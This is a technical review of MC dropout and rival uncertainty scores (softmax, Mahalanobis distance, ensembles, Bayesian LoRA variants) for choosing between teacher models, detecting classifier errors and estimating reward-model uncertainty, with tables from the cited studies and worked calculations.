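| | AG News, equal teachers | AG News, unequal teachers | THUCNews, equal teachers | THUCNews, unequal teachers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 59.8 | 76.6 | 93.1 | 79.3 |
| Vanilla KD | 63.1 | 79.6 | 94.9 | 82.9 |
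| UHC | 78.8 | 78.3 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| Dropout entropy, hard rule | 87.0 | 78.3 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| Dropout entropy, soft rule | 87.1 | 80.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

On AG News, the advantage of dropout nearly disappeared. The hard rule, the one that chooses a teacher, scored 1.3 points below vanilla KD. The soft rule scored 1.0 point above it, a difference Li and colleagues do not mark as significant. On THUCNews, both rules kept a significant lead of about 3 points over UHC.

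On AG News, the unequal teachers' accuracy was within 0.3 points of the equal teachers', but, surprisingly, vanilla KD gained more than 16 points from the change and the hard dropout rule lost almost 9. How well a combination method works therefore depends heavily on properties of the teachers other than their accuracy. This makes it risky to generalise from the 22-point gain in the earlier AG News test, which seems to rest on a single pair of teachers. Repeating that test with ten separately trained pairs would show whether the gain is typical.

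### Other datasets, another language and entity recognition

Li and colleagues also combined teachers trained on different datasets, each covering all the labels of its own dataset. With AG News and Google Snippets, the hard rule reached 76.3% and vanilla KD 75.1%, a difference they do not mark as significant. The label sets were formally separate, but both datasets have classes called Business and Sports, so both teachers could be competent on a sports article.

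Their most puzzling result comes from an English teacher trained on AG News and a Chinese one trained on THUCNews, both versions of a multilingual BERT. The student reached 68.1% accuracy with the hard rule and 65.6% with the soft rule, while every baseline scored between 53.5% and 54.6%. This is the largest gain in any of the cross-dataset tests, but a simple language detector could pick the right teacher for almost every text. With teachers as accurate as those in the main experiment, choosing by language would give well over 90% accuracy.

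The Chinese teacher alone scored 54.6% on the combined test set, about what a good classifier of Chinese texts would score if the set pooled all 10,000 Chinese and 7,600 English test texts. The English teacher scored 0.5%, which on the same assumption means it was right on about 1% of the English texts, while guessing among four topics would give 25%. Something was probably wrong with that teacher or with how its labels were matched to the student's. If the student did as well as the Chinese teacher on the Chinese texts, it was right on only about 31% of the English ones. The test therefore can't distinguish between dropout failing to identify the English teacher and dropout identifying a teacher that was useless.

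In named entity recognition, a model tags each word with the type of name it belongs to, such as person or place, or marks it as not part of a name. Li and colleagues divided the types between two teachers and applied their method word by word. On CoNLL 2003, which has four types, the hard rule reached an F1 score of 85.3, against 83.9 for the best baseline. On OntoNotes 5.0, which has 18 types, it reached 59.8, against 55.2.

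To get this result, Li and colleagues had to change the score. A teacher for persons and miscellaneous names will confidently tag a company's name as not part of a name, so its entropy is low on words it cannot label correctly. Suppose it gives probabilities of 0.99 to "not a name", 0.006 to "person" and 0.004 to "miscellaneous". The normalised entropy over all three is 0.06. They instead computed entropy over the name types only. Here, that means rescaling the last two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.97.

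These teachers can tag a word "not a name", which is something like the "none of these" option that ordinary topic classifiers lack. But a teacher that confidently chooses this tag has low entropy, so selecting by entropy treats it as competent. The tag may be a better guide than its entropy, since if one teacher tags a word as a company and another tags it "not a name", the first is probably the right teacher for that word. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule.

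### Where the rule chose the wrong teacher

Li and colleagues directly report selection accuracy only for the THUCNews training texts. The right teacher had the higher dropout entropy on 2.8% of them, about 1,400 of 50,000, so the selection accuracy was 97.2%.

The rule made more mistakes in some classes than in others. It often failed on real estate stories, which even a model trained on all the labels tended to confuse with politics and finance, classes that belonged to the other teacher. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between classes explains part of the errors. But *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models* notes that the rule also failed unusually often on technology and finance stories, which the model trained on all the labels hardly ever got wrong. Li and colleagues left this for future work, and the published version no longer mentions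 the contrast.

On texts where the wrong teacher was chosen, the margin averaged only 0.04, and re-weighting made these texts count for very little in the student's training. Under the soft rule, a margin of 0.04 still leaves the right teacher with 45% of the weight.

The 2.8% figure is probably the best case, for two reasons. First, on THUCNews the ensemble already chose well and a single pass gave nearly the same student accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about cases where dropout is needed. Second, Vijayaraghavan, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Regulated Data-Free Knowledge Amalgamation for Text Classification* that the method relies on text from the teachers' original training data. The right teacher had therefore already seen most of these texts with their correct labels, which should make it more confident, and more stable under dropout, than it would be on a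 new article.

### What student accuracy implies about the choice

Li and colleagues don't report selection accuracy for AG News, where dropout mattered most. We can't infer it from the student's 87.0%, because a student can do better or worse than its targets. If the wrong choices are scattered at random, they can have little effect on the student, because correct targets for similar articles far outnumber them. But the student will learn errors that follow a pattern, such as always choosing the Business and Science/Technology teacher for match reports about transfer fees.

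The share of wrong teacher choices is only loosely connected to the student's loss of accuracy. On THUCNews, the method chose the wrong teacher for 2.8% of the training texts, and the student was only 0.6 points less accurate than one trained on labels. On AG News the difference was 7.6 points, which could result from a wrong teacher for 8% of the articles or for considerably more. The wrong choices on AG News were probably not all close calls. If they had been, re-weighting would have given them almost no weight, and the student's accuracy should have been nearer to 94.6%.

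Every test also relied on the assumption that each text has a right teacher. Unlabelled text from the web would include recipes and weather reports, which neither news classifier can label correctly, but the hard rule would still choose one of them. Re-weighting would reduce the harm if both classifiers were equally unsure. If one were confident, the margin would be large and the student would learn the wrong label at full weight. A user who applied the hard rule directly to incoming articles, without training a student, would have neither re-weighting nor averaging over similar texts to reduce the errors.

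### Successors

No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues came closest with StrataNet, which trains a student from the same kinds of teachers but without any original text. For each teacher, a language model writes articles on the teacher's topics, guided by the teacher's predictions. StrataNet's student reached 88.8% on AG News and 83.6% on 5Abstracts, compared with 87.1% and 79.3% for the soft dropout rule. However, the dropout figures are copied from Li and colleagues' paper, and the two sets of experiments used different teachers, training texts and student sizes.

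StrataNet judges a teacher's competence by distance instead of dropout. For each class, it fits a normal distribution to the teacher's internal values on the generated articles, then measures how far a new text is from the nearest class. It then subtracts the text's distance to a single distribution fitted to all the classes together, so that a merely unusual text is not treated as outside the teacher's topics. Unlike softmax, this score estimates whether the text belongs to those topics at all. Replacing it with the largest softmax probability, or with the plain distance to the nearest class, made the student worse. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not try dropout as a replacement, so there is not yet a controlled comparison of the two signals.

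Other researchers have avoided choosing a model for each input. *HM3* (2024) merges the weights of BERT classifiers with different label sets into one model. In its first case study, merging a hate-speech detector with a jailbreak detector produced models that outperformed both (jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). *UNIFORM* (2025) trains an image classifier on the combined labels of many existing models and settles disagreements by voting. In medical imaging, *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) does use uncertainty, but it averages single-pass entropy over a whole batch of unlabelled images and gives the more confident models a larger share in a merged model. Averaging reduces noise, but it helps only if the images in a batch come from the same source.

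*Mediator* (Lai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared larger language models, using versions of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned separately for mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Using the matching model for each task gave an average accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 45.0% for averaging the three models' weights. The method uses a router to estimate which task an input belongs to, and blends the most probable models when the router is unsure. Because this uncertainty comes from the router, the candidate models need no dropout passes.

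Distillation work still uses dropout, but in a smaller role. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) measures mutual information over three passes to compare a teacher with its student. On the same 500 texts and at the same dropout rate, average mutual information was 0.049 for the teacher GPT2-XL and 0.152 for the teacher OPT-2.7B, although the probability of the top answer moved by about the same amount in both. The method therefore compares each model's scores with its own recent scores, not with the other model's raw values. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) uses dropout only to study when a teacher can be trusted, and takes the training targets from an ordinary single pass.

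## Benchmarks: does dropout find a model's own errors better than softmax?

Few studies have tested dropout as a way to choose between models, but many have tested how well it detects a model's errors. Researchers fine-tune one model, run it on labelled test examples and mark each answer right or wrong. They check whether the uncertainty score is higher for the wrong answers. The baseline is usually the largest softmax probability from an ordinary run. With two labels, this ranks answers exactly as single-pass entropy does.

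### How the tests score a ranking

Some studies use AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. Others use the risk–coverage curve, which *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) defines for a system that answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the curve is the average risk over all thresholds, so a smaller area is better.

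Suppose a model gives five answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the risk is 0 until the model answers all five inputs, and then it is 0.2. The average over the five coverage levels is 0.04. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, and the average is 0.46.

The risk–coverage area also depends on accuracy. With two wrong answers out of five, even a perfect ranking gives an area of 0.13. This complicates tests of dropout, because averaging over passes can change the answers as well as the uncertainty. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020), in *To BAN or Not to BAN*, used dropout in all layers of BERT to detect hate speech. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.4% in English, from 70.8% to 71.5% in Croatian and from 66.4% to 68.4% in Slovene. These gains are all within one standard deviation, but if they are real, a smaller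 area could come partly from better answers rather than a better ranking.

### Dropout in all layers or only the last

The clearest early result came in 2021, when Shelmanov and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA on three two-label tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained three models per task and ran 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1, with dropout either in every layer or only in the last one. The table gives the softmax baseline's AUROC in percent and the change in points for each dropout score:

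| | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| All layers, sampled maximum probability | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| All layers, probability variance | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| All layers, mutual information | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Last layer, sampled maximum probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Last layer, probability variance | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Last layer, mutual information | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

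Dropout beat softmax on every task when applied in all layers, but on none when applied only in the last layer. The approximations for two-label models may explain the last-layer result. If the last layer adds only a small spread s to the margin m, the averaged probability barely changes, so sampled maximum probability ranks answers almost as softmax does. Mutual information is then approximately ½ p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of the top label. If s is the same for every input, mutual information also gives the softmax ranking. But s may grow with the margin, as it did in some of Verdoja and Kyrki's small networks.

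Suppose s is a tenth of the margin m. An answer with a margin of 0.5 has a probability of 0.62 and a mutual information of about 0.0003. An answer with a margin of 5 has a probability of 0.993 and a mutual information of about 0.0008, so mutual information ranks the less probable answer as safer. Probability variance ranks this pair correctly but misranks others, such as answers with margins of 0.5 and 2. That would fit probability variance's smaller losses in the table.

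Dropout in all layers is the version that works, but it is also the slowest. On the SST-2 test examples, an ordinary run took 3.07 seconds. With dropout in the last layer, 20 passes took 3.17 seconds because they repeat only that layer. With dropout in all layers, 20 passes took 65.5 seconds.

The gains also varied with the model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, dropout in all layers raised AUROC by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. Shelmanov and colleagues used only 2% of the SST-2 training set to imitate a shortage of data, so the SST-2 gains may not hold for a model with plenty of training examples.

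Holm and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, finding that softmax was competitive with dropout on five datasets and sometimes better. One test removed the least certain articles and measured the F1 score on the rest. On 20 newsgroup subjects, with 40% of the articles removed, the F1 score was 0.974 for softmax and 0.949 for averaged dropout probabilities. The expected calibration errors of the two methods differed by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

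However, Holm and colleagues switched on only the final dropout layer. Their classifier was a small convolutional network that took its input from BERT, so they applied no dropout to BERT itself. Their result therefore agrees with the bottom half of the table above, and they acknowledge that dropout throughout the network might do better. Even the limited version helped in one case. When they added random noise to BERT's output, softmax became far too confident, while the confidence of the dropout average stayed closer to its accuracy.

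Holm and colleagues found that dropout took at least ten times as long as softmax, while Shelmanov and colleagues found that the last-layer version added almost no time. This is probably because they timed different things. Holm and colleagues' single softmax run over about 4,000 newsgroup articles took 0.013 seconds, which is too fast to include BERT. Repeating the last part of the small network 50 times takes much longer than running that network once, but it would add little to the time of a full BERT run.

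These results favor turning on every dropout layer and running the full passes when choosing between models. Finer choices about where to apply dropout are still unsettled. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) varies dropout separately in the attention and feed-forward parts of 19 models, and notes that most earlier work did not isolate the effect of placement.

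### Distance scores and ensembles

Other scores may do better than dropout, even though it beats softmax. In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues compared dropout with two alternatives on the same three tasks and on named entity recognition (CoNLL-2003), again with ELECTRA.

The first alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the training examples inside the network. Let h be the vector of values the network computes for the input just before classification, μ_c the average of that vector over the training examples of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the training vectors. The score is

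min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to distance in directions where the training examples vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a distance of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 16 in the second. Computing the score takes only one run of the model. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a version with spectral normalisation, which limits how much the classification head can stretch distances between inputs.

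The second alternative is a deep ensemble of several models, each trained on a different random 90% sample of the training data. The table gives risk–coverage areas on a cumulative scale, which differs from the average risk above, so the values are comparable only within a column.

| | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | Entities, by word | Entities, by sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
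| MC dropout, sampled maximum probability | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| MC dropout, probability variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 6.3 | 16.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 | 17.3 |
| Deep ensemble, sampled maximum probability | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 | 13.9 |

On the three classification tasks, the distance scores did about as well as dropout or slightly better, with a small fraction of the computation. On individual words in entity recognition, dropout gave almost no gain over softmax and the distance scores were worse, but the ensemble cut the area by about a third. The separately trained models apparently gave different answers on some words where the masked copies of one model made the same mistake.

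The large improvement on MRPC needs some caution. The softmax area had a standard deviation of 8.1 across six training runs, compared with 1.2 for dropout variance, so a few bad runs may account for much of the gap. A training penalty on confident mistakes also reduced the softmax area on MRPC to 14.6, with no extra passes, though it made the result on CoLA worse. In practice, the difference between scores can be modest. To simulate checking by a human expert, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the 20% of MRPC answers that a dropout score marked as least certain with the correct labels. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 96.0%, which was 1.3 points higher than with softmax. (That model had also used the training penalty.)

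Unlike dropout, distance scores require the class averages and the covariance matrix. Someone who has only the finished weights cannot compute these statistics without training examples, although developers could publish the statistics with the model. StrataNet, described in the previous section, avoids the need for training examples by computing its distances from generated articles.

### More tasks, and some failures

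Varshney and colleagues tested BERT on 17 datasets in 2022. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, in percent, first for softmax and then for 30 dropout passes. The second column is an average over datasets from other sources, and the third is an average over adversarial datasets, which are designed to make models fail.

| Training data | Same source | Other sources | Adversarial |
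| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 2.00 → 1.80 | 31.72 → 23.61 | 60.90 → 62.52 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 6.13 → 5.35 | 40.46 → 38.21 | 63.88 → 65.62 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 6.71 → 6.00 | 46.73 → 44.35 | 33.69 → 33.05 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 2.78 → 2.47 | 23.34 → 23.81 | 32.40 → 32.47 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 5.47 → 4.92 | 16.48 → 16.18 | 28.39 → 29.18 |
| DNLI (entailment in dialogue) | 7.36 → 6.69 | 53.59 → 53.67 | 51.85 → 53.24 |

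Varshney and colleagues describe the gains on familiar data as very small and conclude that no method consistently and considerably beats softmax. They cite an average improvement of 0.28 on the entailment tasks, which matches their results for 10 passes. With 30 passes, the average is 0.51. In relative terms, dropout reduced the area by 9% to 13% on all six training sets, a small but steady gain.

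The gain mostly disappeared on entailment data from other sources, and dropout usually made results worse on adversarial data. The adversarial paraphrase sets contain sentence pairs with scrambled word order, which can share most of their words but differ in meaning. Varshney and colleagues suggest that averaging fails there because the individual masked networks are so inaccurate. If every masked network treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning, they will all give the same wrong answer.

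Switching on all of a model's dropout layers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) tested image models and BERT, using BERT's existing dropout layers at a rate of 0.1, and found that dropout was slightly worse than softmax for deciding when a model should abstain.

More recent work uses harder data. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) used dropout in all layers of models fine-tuned on clinical records. On their scale, 0 means no better than abstaining at random and 1 means a perfect ranking. The hybrid score in the last row combines softmax uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance.

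| | Hospital mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | Medical codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| MC dropout, sampled maximum probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.49 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid score | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Dropout was best at finding errors in mortality prediction, a two-label task, but worse than random on medical codes, where one document can have many correct labels. On the outpatient data, it beat softmax only if the user chose the right dropout score. On five mental-health datasets, the differences between dropout and softmax were smaller than the variation between runs. The softmax entropy baseline's score of −0.27 on mortality also looks wrong, because with two labels entropy should rank answers exactly as the largest probability does.

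### Unfamiliar text and scarce data

A selection rule has to notice foreign inputs, so tests of out-of-distribution detection are closer to its task than tests of error detection. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, trained classifiers on newsgroup articles, on questions (TREC) and on film reviews (SST). They then mixed in text from five other collections and averaged the largest probability over ten dropout passes. They tested both BERT and a GRU, an older kind of network that reads text word by word and had no pre-training here. The table gives the average AUROC in percent:

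| Training data | GRU, softmax | GRU, dropout | BERT, softmax | BERT, dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.0 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| TREC | 81.4 | 84.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| SST | 61.8 | 63.1 | 75.6 | 73.8 |

Dropout helped the GRU on all three datasets but helped BERT on only one, and by a single point. The worst case was BERT trained on TREC with image captions as the out-of-distribution texts, where the AUROC was 32% with softmax and 35% with dropout. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier was usually more confident about captions than about the questions it was trained to classify. If such a model were one of the candidates, it could easily be chosen for texts unlike its training data, with or without dropout.

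Training on examples of foreign text made a much larger difference. In Hu and Khan's own method, the classifier estimates the amount of evidence for each class. A 50–50 prediction can result from strong evidence for both classes or from no evidence for either, but only the second case counts as ignorance. With Wikipedia sentences and artificially distorted inputs as examples of foreign text, the method reached averages of 99.7%, 99.4% and 91.9% on the three datasets. It requires retraining the classifier, so someone who receives finished models can't use it.

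Dropout does somewhat better in newer tests on BERT but still ranks below ensembles. In a sentiment test, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports that dropout improved only out-of-distribution detection and a deep ensemble was best overall. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) finds dropout close to an ensemble in accuracy but weaker at detecting foreign text. The ensembles in both papers consist of three classification heads on one shared, fine-tuned BERT, so they need far less compute than three full models.

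Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, studied what happens when training data are scarce. They sorted English voice commands, tagged names in Danish news and tagged parts of speech in Finnish. For out-of-distribution text they used commands outside the known classes, Danish tweets, and Finnish sources such as hospital records and poetry. The table gives the best AUROC that each model reached with any of several uncertainty measures:

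| | English | Danish | Finnish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| BERT with a density score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

LSTMs are another older kind of network without pre-training. The English result is weak evidence about dropout, because the training of the BERT with dropout had probably gone wrong. It was right only 45% of the time, compared with 79% for the other BERT. In Danish and Finnish, dropout and the density score, which resembles the Mahalanobis distance, were about equal. The best measure for the dropout model was mutual information in English, a score computed from the logits in Danish, and dropout entropy in Finnish, so someone without labels can't know which to use.

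Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether models were more uncertain on words where their loss was higher. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the Danish BERT model with dropout, τ fell from 0.42 on news to 0.17 on tweets, while for a single LSTM it fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. BERT's uncertainty scores were therefore less informative about its errors on the unfamiliar text, where a user would need them more.

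More training data did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. When Ulmer and colleagues trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 Danish sentences, larger training sets made the pre-trained models better at telling tweets from news. But for the BERT with the density score, uncertainty on the tweets tracked the loss best with the smallest training set. They speculate that longer fine-tuning makes a model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty. The result suggests caution when comparing candidates trained on very different amounts of data, although this comparison did not single out dropout.

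### From ranking answers to ranking models

Softmax confidence can rank a model's answers well within each of two groups of questions but poorly when the groups are mixed. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes a model whose softmax confidence was too low on familiar questions and too high on unfamiliar ones. An answer with a confidence of 0.7 was therefore more likely to be right if the question was familiar. When the two kinds of question were mixed, a single confidence threshold accepted too many unfamiliar ones.

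Choosing between candidates raises the same problem, with two models instead of two sources of questions. None of the benchmarks above compares different models' scores on the same input, but their results suggest that dropout could affect candidates unequally. On MRPC, mutual information improved error detection by 7.5 points for ELECTRA but only 2.4 for DistilBERT. If dropout raises uncertainty more on ELECTRA's mistakes than on DistilBERT's, a rule that picks the model with the lowest uncertainty could favor DistilBERT because dropout is worse at exposing its errors.

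The hybrid score from the medical study suggests a possible remedy. Vazhentsev and colleagues combine two scores with different scales by replacing each score with its rank among reference examples. One could rank each candidate model's scores in the same way, so that a score would mean "more uncertain than 90% of this model's own examples". This requires a set of familiar texts for every candidate, but the texts don't need labels.

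The same datasets would allow a direct test. Researchers could train two classifiers, each on half of the 20 newsgroup subjects, run both on every test article with and without dropout, and count how often the classifier trained on the article's subject has the lower entropy.

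## Studies of large language models: what remains of the method when dropout is absent from training?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and its relatives, which were trained with dropout. Many recent large language models were not. MC dropout can still run on such a model, but the masks disturb a network that was never trained to handle them. A wide spread between passes may then reflect general damage to the network rather than uncertainty about the input.

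### Pre-training without dropout

Dropout guards against overfitting, which is most likely when a network sees the same examples many times, but large language models usually go through their pre-training text only once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, describe how the usual dropout rate fell from 0.5 in the first experiments to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and note that the developers of LLaMA report no dropout.

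Researchers pre-trained BERT-base and two sizes of Pythia, an open GPT-style model, with and without dropout to test whether it should be left out. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. The difference on entailment was marginal. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. Developers therefore have little reason to bring dropout back just to get an uncertainty score.

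Fine-tuning can reintroduce dropout, because it often repeats a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned their BERT models, whether or not pre-training had used it. A candidate model fine-tuned this way has had some training with dropout masks, but someone who downloads only the finished weights may not know whether it has.

Their experiments also suggest what dropout masks might do to a model trained without dropout. They tried to change single facts stored in the BERT models, and one editing method succeeded more often on models pre-trained without dropout. They explain this by proposing that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact. If so, at a dropout rate of 0.1, a fact that depends on one unit would disappear in 10% of passes, while a fact with three independent copies would disappear in 0.1%. This explanation is only a hypothesis,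 and they found no difference between the models when they used a second editing method.

General damage of this kind could reverse a correct choice. Suppose that under dropout the right model has an average margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong model has an average margin of 6 with a standard deviation of 6. The earlier approximation for two labels gives averaged probabilities of 0.93 and 0.82, so the rule picks the right model. Now suppose the masks also damage both models, adding independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 to each margin. The probabilities become 0.71 and 0.77, and the rule picks the wrong model. The added variation lowers the right model's probability more because its average margin is smaller.

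Gal and Ghahramani's derivation doesn't help here either, because it assumes training with random masks.

### Forcing dropout on

The simplest workaround is to switch dropout on anyway. *Distilling What Matters*, the distillation method that compares each model's dropout scores with its own recent scores, puts every dropout layer into training mode, sets the rate in the attention layers to 0.1, and restores the original settings afterwards. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, so dropout there randomly cuts some of those links. A dropout layer whose rate is zero has no effect even in training mode, so in a model shipped with all its rates at zero, only the attention layers would vary.

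The paper includes a check that the resulting score is not constant. All 500 test texts had a mutual information above zero over three passes, ranging from 0.013 to 0.107 for GPT2-XL and from 0.057 to 0.239 for OPT-2.7B. But almost any random disturbance would give values above zero, since the passes only need to differ. GPT-2 is also a poor test of whether the method works on models trained without dropout, because its developers trained it with dropout.

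A more informative test used OpenLLaMA-7B, an open reproduction of LLaMA, as the teacher. The method skips a training batch when mutual information is high for the teacher and low for the student, each relative to that model's own values. Another language model graded the teacher's answers for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The average grade was 25.2 where the method would skip and 28.6 elsewhere. The difference was in the expected direction but small, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06, and p = 0.26 in a second test that divided the texts differently). Because the skipping rule also depends on the student, even a clear result would not have shown that the teacher's mutual information alone predicts accuracy.

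With the paper's own training loss, skipping these batches raised the students' average ROUGE-L score (a measure of overlap with reference answers) for all five teacher-student pairs, by 0.46 to 2.90 points. With the usual distillation loss, it lowered the average for all five, by 0.05 to 3.91 points. If high mutual information reliably marked bad teaching, we would expect skipping these batches to help with the usual loss too.

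The extra passes are also expensive. With three passes per model, one round of training on instruction data took 7,860 seconds instead of 5,520, and on code the overhead was about 170%. *Distilling What Matters* therefore offers single-pass entropy as a cheaper substitute, with an argument in two steps:

1. Large language models are overconfident, so each stochastic pass has an entropy near zero. Mutual information is then almost equal to dropout entropy.
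2. The ordinary prediction is close to the average of the passes, so its entropy is close to the dropout entropy.

The second step assumes that the predictions with dropout on and off agree. If they did, dropout entropy would choose the same model as single-pass entropy, and the extra passes would be unnecessary. The case that matters for choosing a model is when they differ, as in the earlier worked example, where the wrong classifier gave its top label a probability of 0.99 with dropout off and 0.71 on average with dropout on.

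### Dropout just before the output layer

Another option is to add a dropout layer to the large model and fine-tune with it in place. MCD-DPO does this for reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers train them on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the usual model of preferences is

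P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) obtains the reward from a language model π and the version π_ref from which its fine-tuning started:

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Here λ is a constant and Z(x) is a normalising term. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses under one model. It can differ between models, which makes their raw rewards hard to compare. The missing denominator causes a similar problem with softmax.

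MCD-DPO places dropout immediately before the layer that produces the token probabilities. At inference it draws 20 masks, computes the reward under each, and uses the standard deviation of the rewards, u, as the uncertainty. The masks don't change the rest of the network, so u does not measure instability in the earlier layers. In the tests on ELECTRA, dropout in the last layer alone was never better than softmax at finding errors.

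*RewardUQ* (2026) compares MCD-DPO with three other methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small output networks on top of a frozen language model
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- A single linear output layer with an approximate posterior over its weights

The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models and versions of them already fine-tuned as reward models. The computation required limited MCD-DPO and the LoRA ensemble to models of at most 4 billion parameters. Training used three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and the tests used a separate dataset, RewardBench.

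For most methods, including MCD-DPO, each reward gets an interval such as r ± 2u, and a preference counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, a u of 0.1 for each gives a confident preference, but a u of 0.2 does not. The ranking score then combines the share of pairs with a confident correct preference (CT), the share with a confident wrong one (CF) and the overall accuracy w:

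score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model that is correct on 80% of pairs, confident and correct on 60%, and confident and wrong on 5% scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57.

The linear layer had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on the smallest set of preferences. The size and starting point of the base model mattered more than the choice of method.

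When training started from the general-purpose models, MCD-DPO and the LoRA ensemble did better than the two methods that kept the language model frozen. *RewardUQ* attributes this to training the whole model, which improves its internal representations for the task. The advantage is therefore not evidence that the dropout masks help. Because all four methods estimate uncertainty, the comparison also doesn't show how much dropout adds to an ordinary DPO model.

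### Dropout inside adapters, and its rivals

People often fine-tune large models with LoRA adapters. For an original weight matrix W₀, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

(W₀ + BA) h

where h is the layer's input. Only A and B change in training. If the inner dimension of the product (its rank) is 8, BA is the sum of eight simple components. Fine-tuning with dropout in the adapter lets A and B adjust to the masks even if W₀ never saw any.

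This makes adapter dropout a better match for the theory than forced dropout, but only the adapter's contribution can vary. Suppose the margin between two labels is 6, and the adapter contributes 1 of it through eight equal components. Dropping each component with probability 0.1 gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.12. If the adapter contributed all 6, the standard deviation would be 0.71. In both cases the averaged probability hardly changes. When several candidates are adapters for one base model, the masks at least disturb the only part that differs between them.

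Several other methods also vary the adapter:

- LoRA ensembles train several adapters separately and average their predictions. Wang and colleagues' averages of five adapters for LLaMA-13b were of this kind.
- Laplace-LoRA takes one trained adapter and approximates the posterior around its weights with a normal distribution.
- BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning, keeps B fixed at inference, and draws a new A for each pass.
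- Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) takes a finished adapter and searches for a suitable amount of normal noise to add to its weights. It needs no further gradient training, which makes it the closest rival to MC dropout for someone with only finished models.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these with MC dropout and its own method, DALorRA. DALorRA randomly removes whole components of BA, like dropout, but learns a separate probability for each component from the data. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this adds 520 parameters to the 4.5 million in the adapters.

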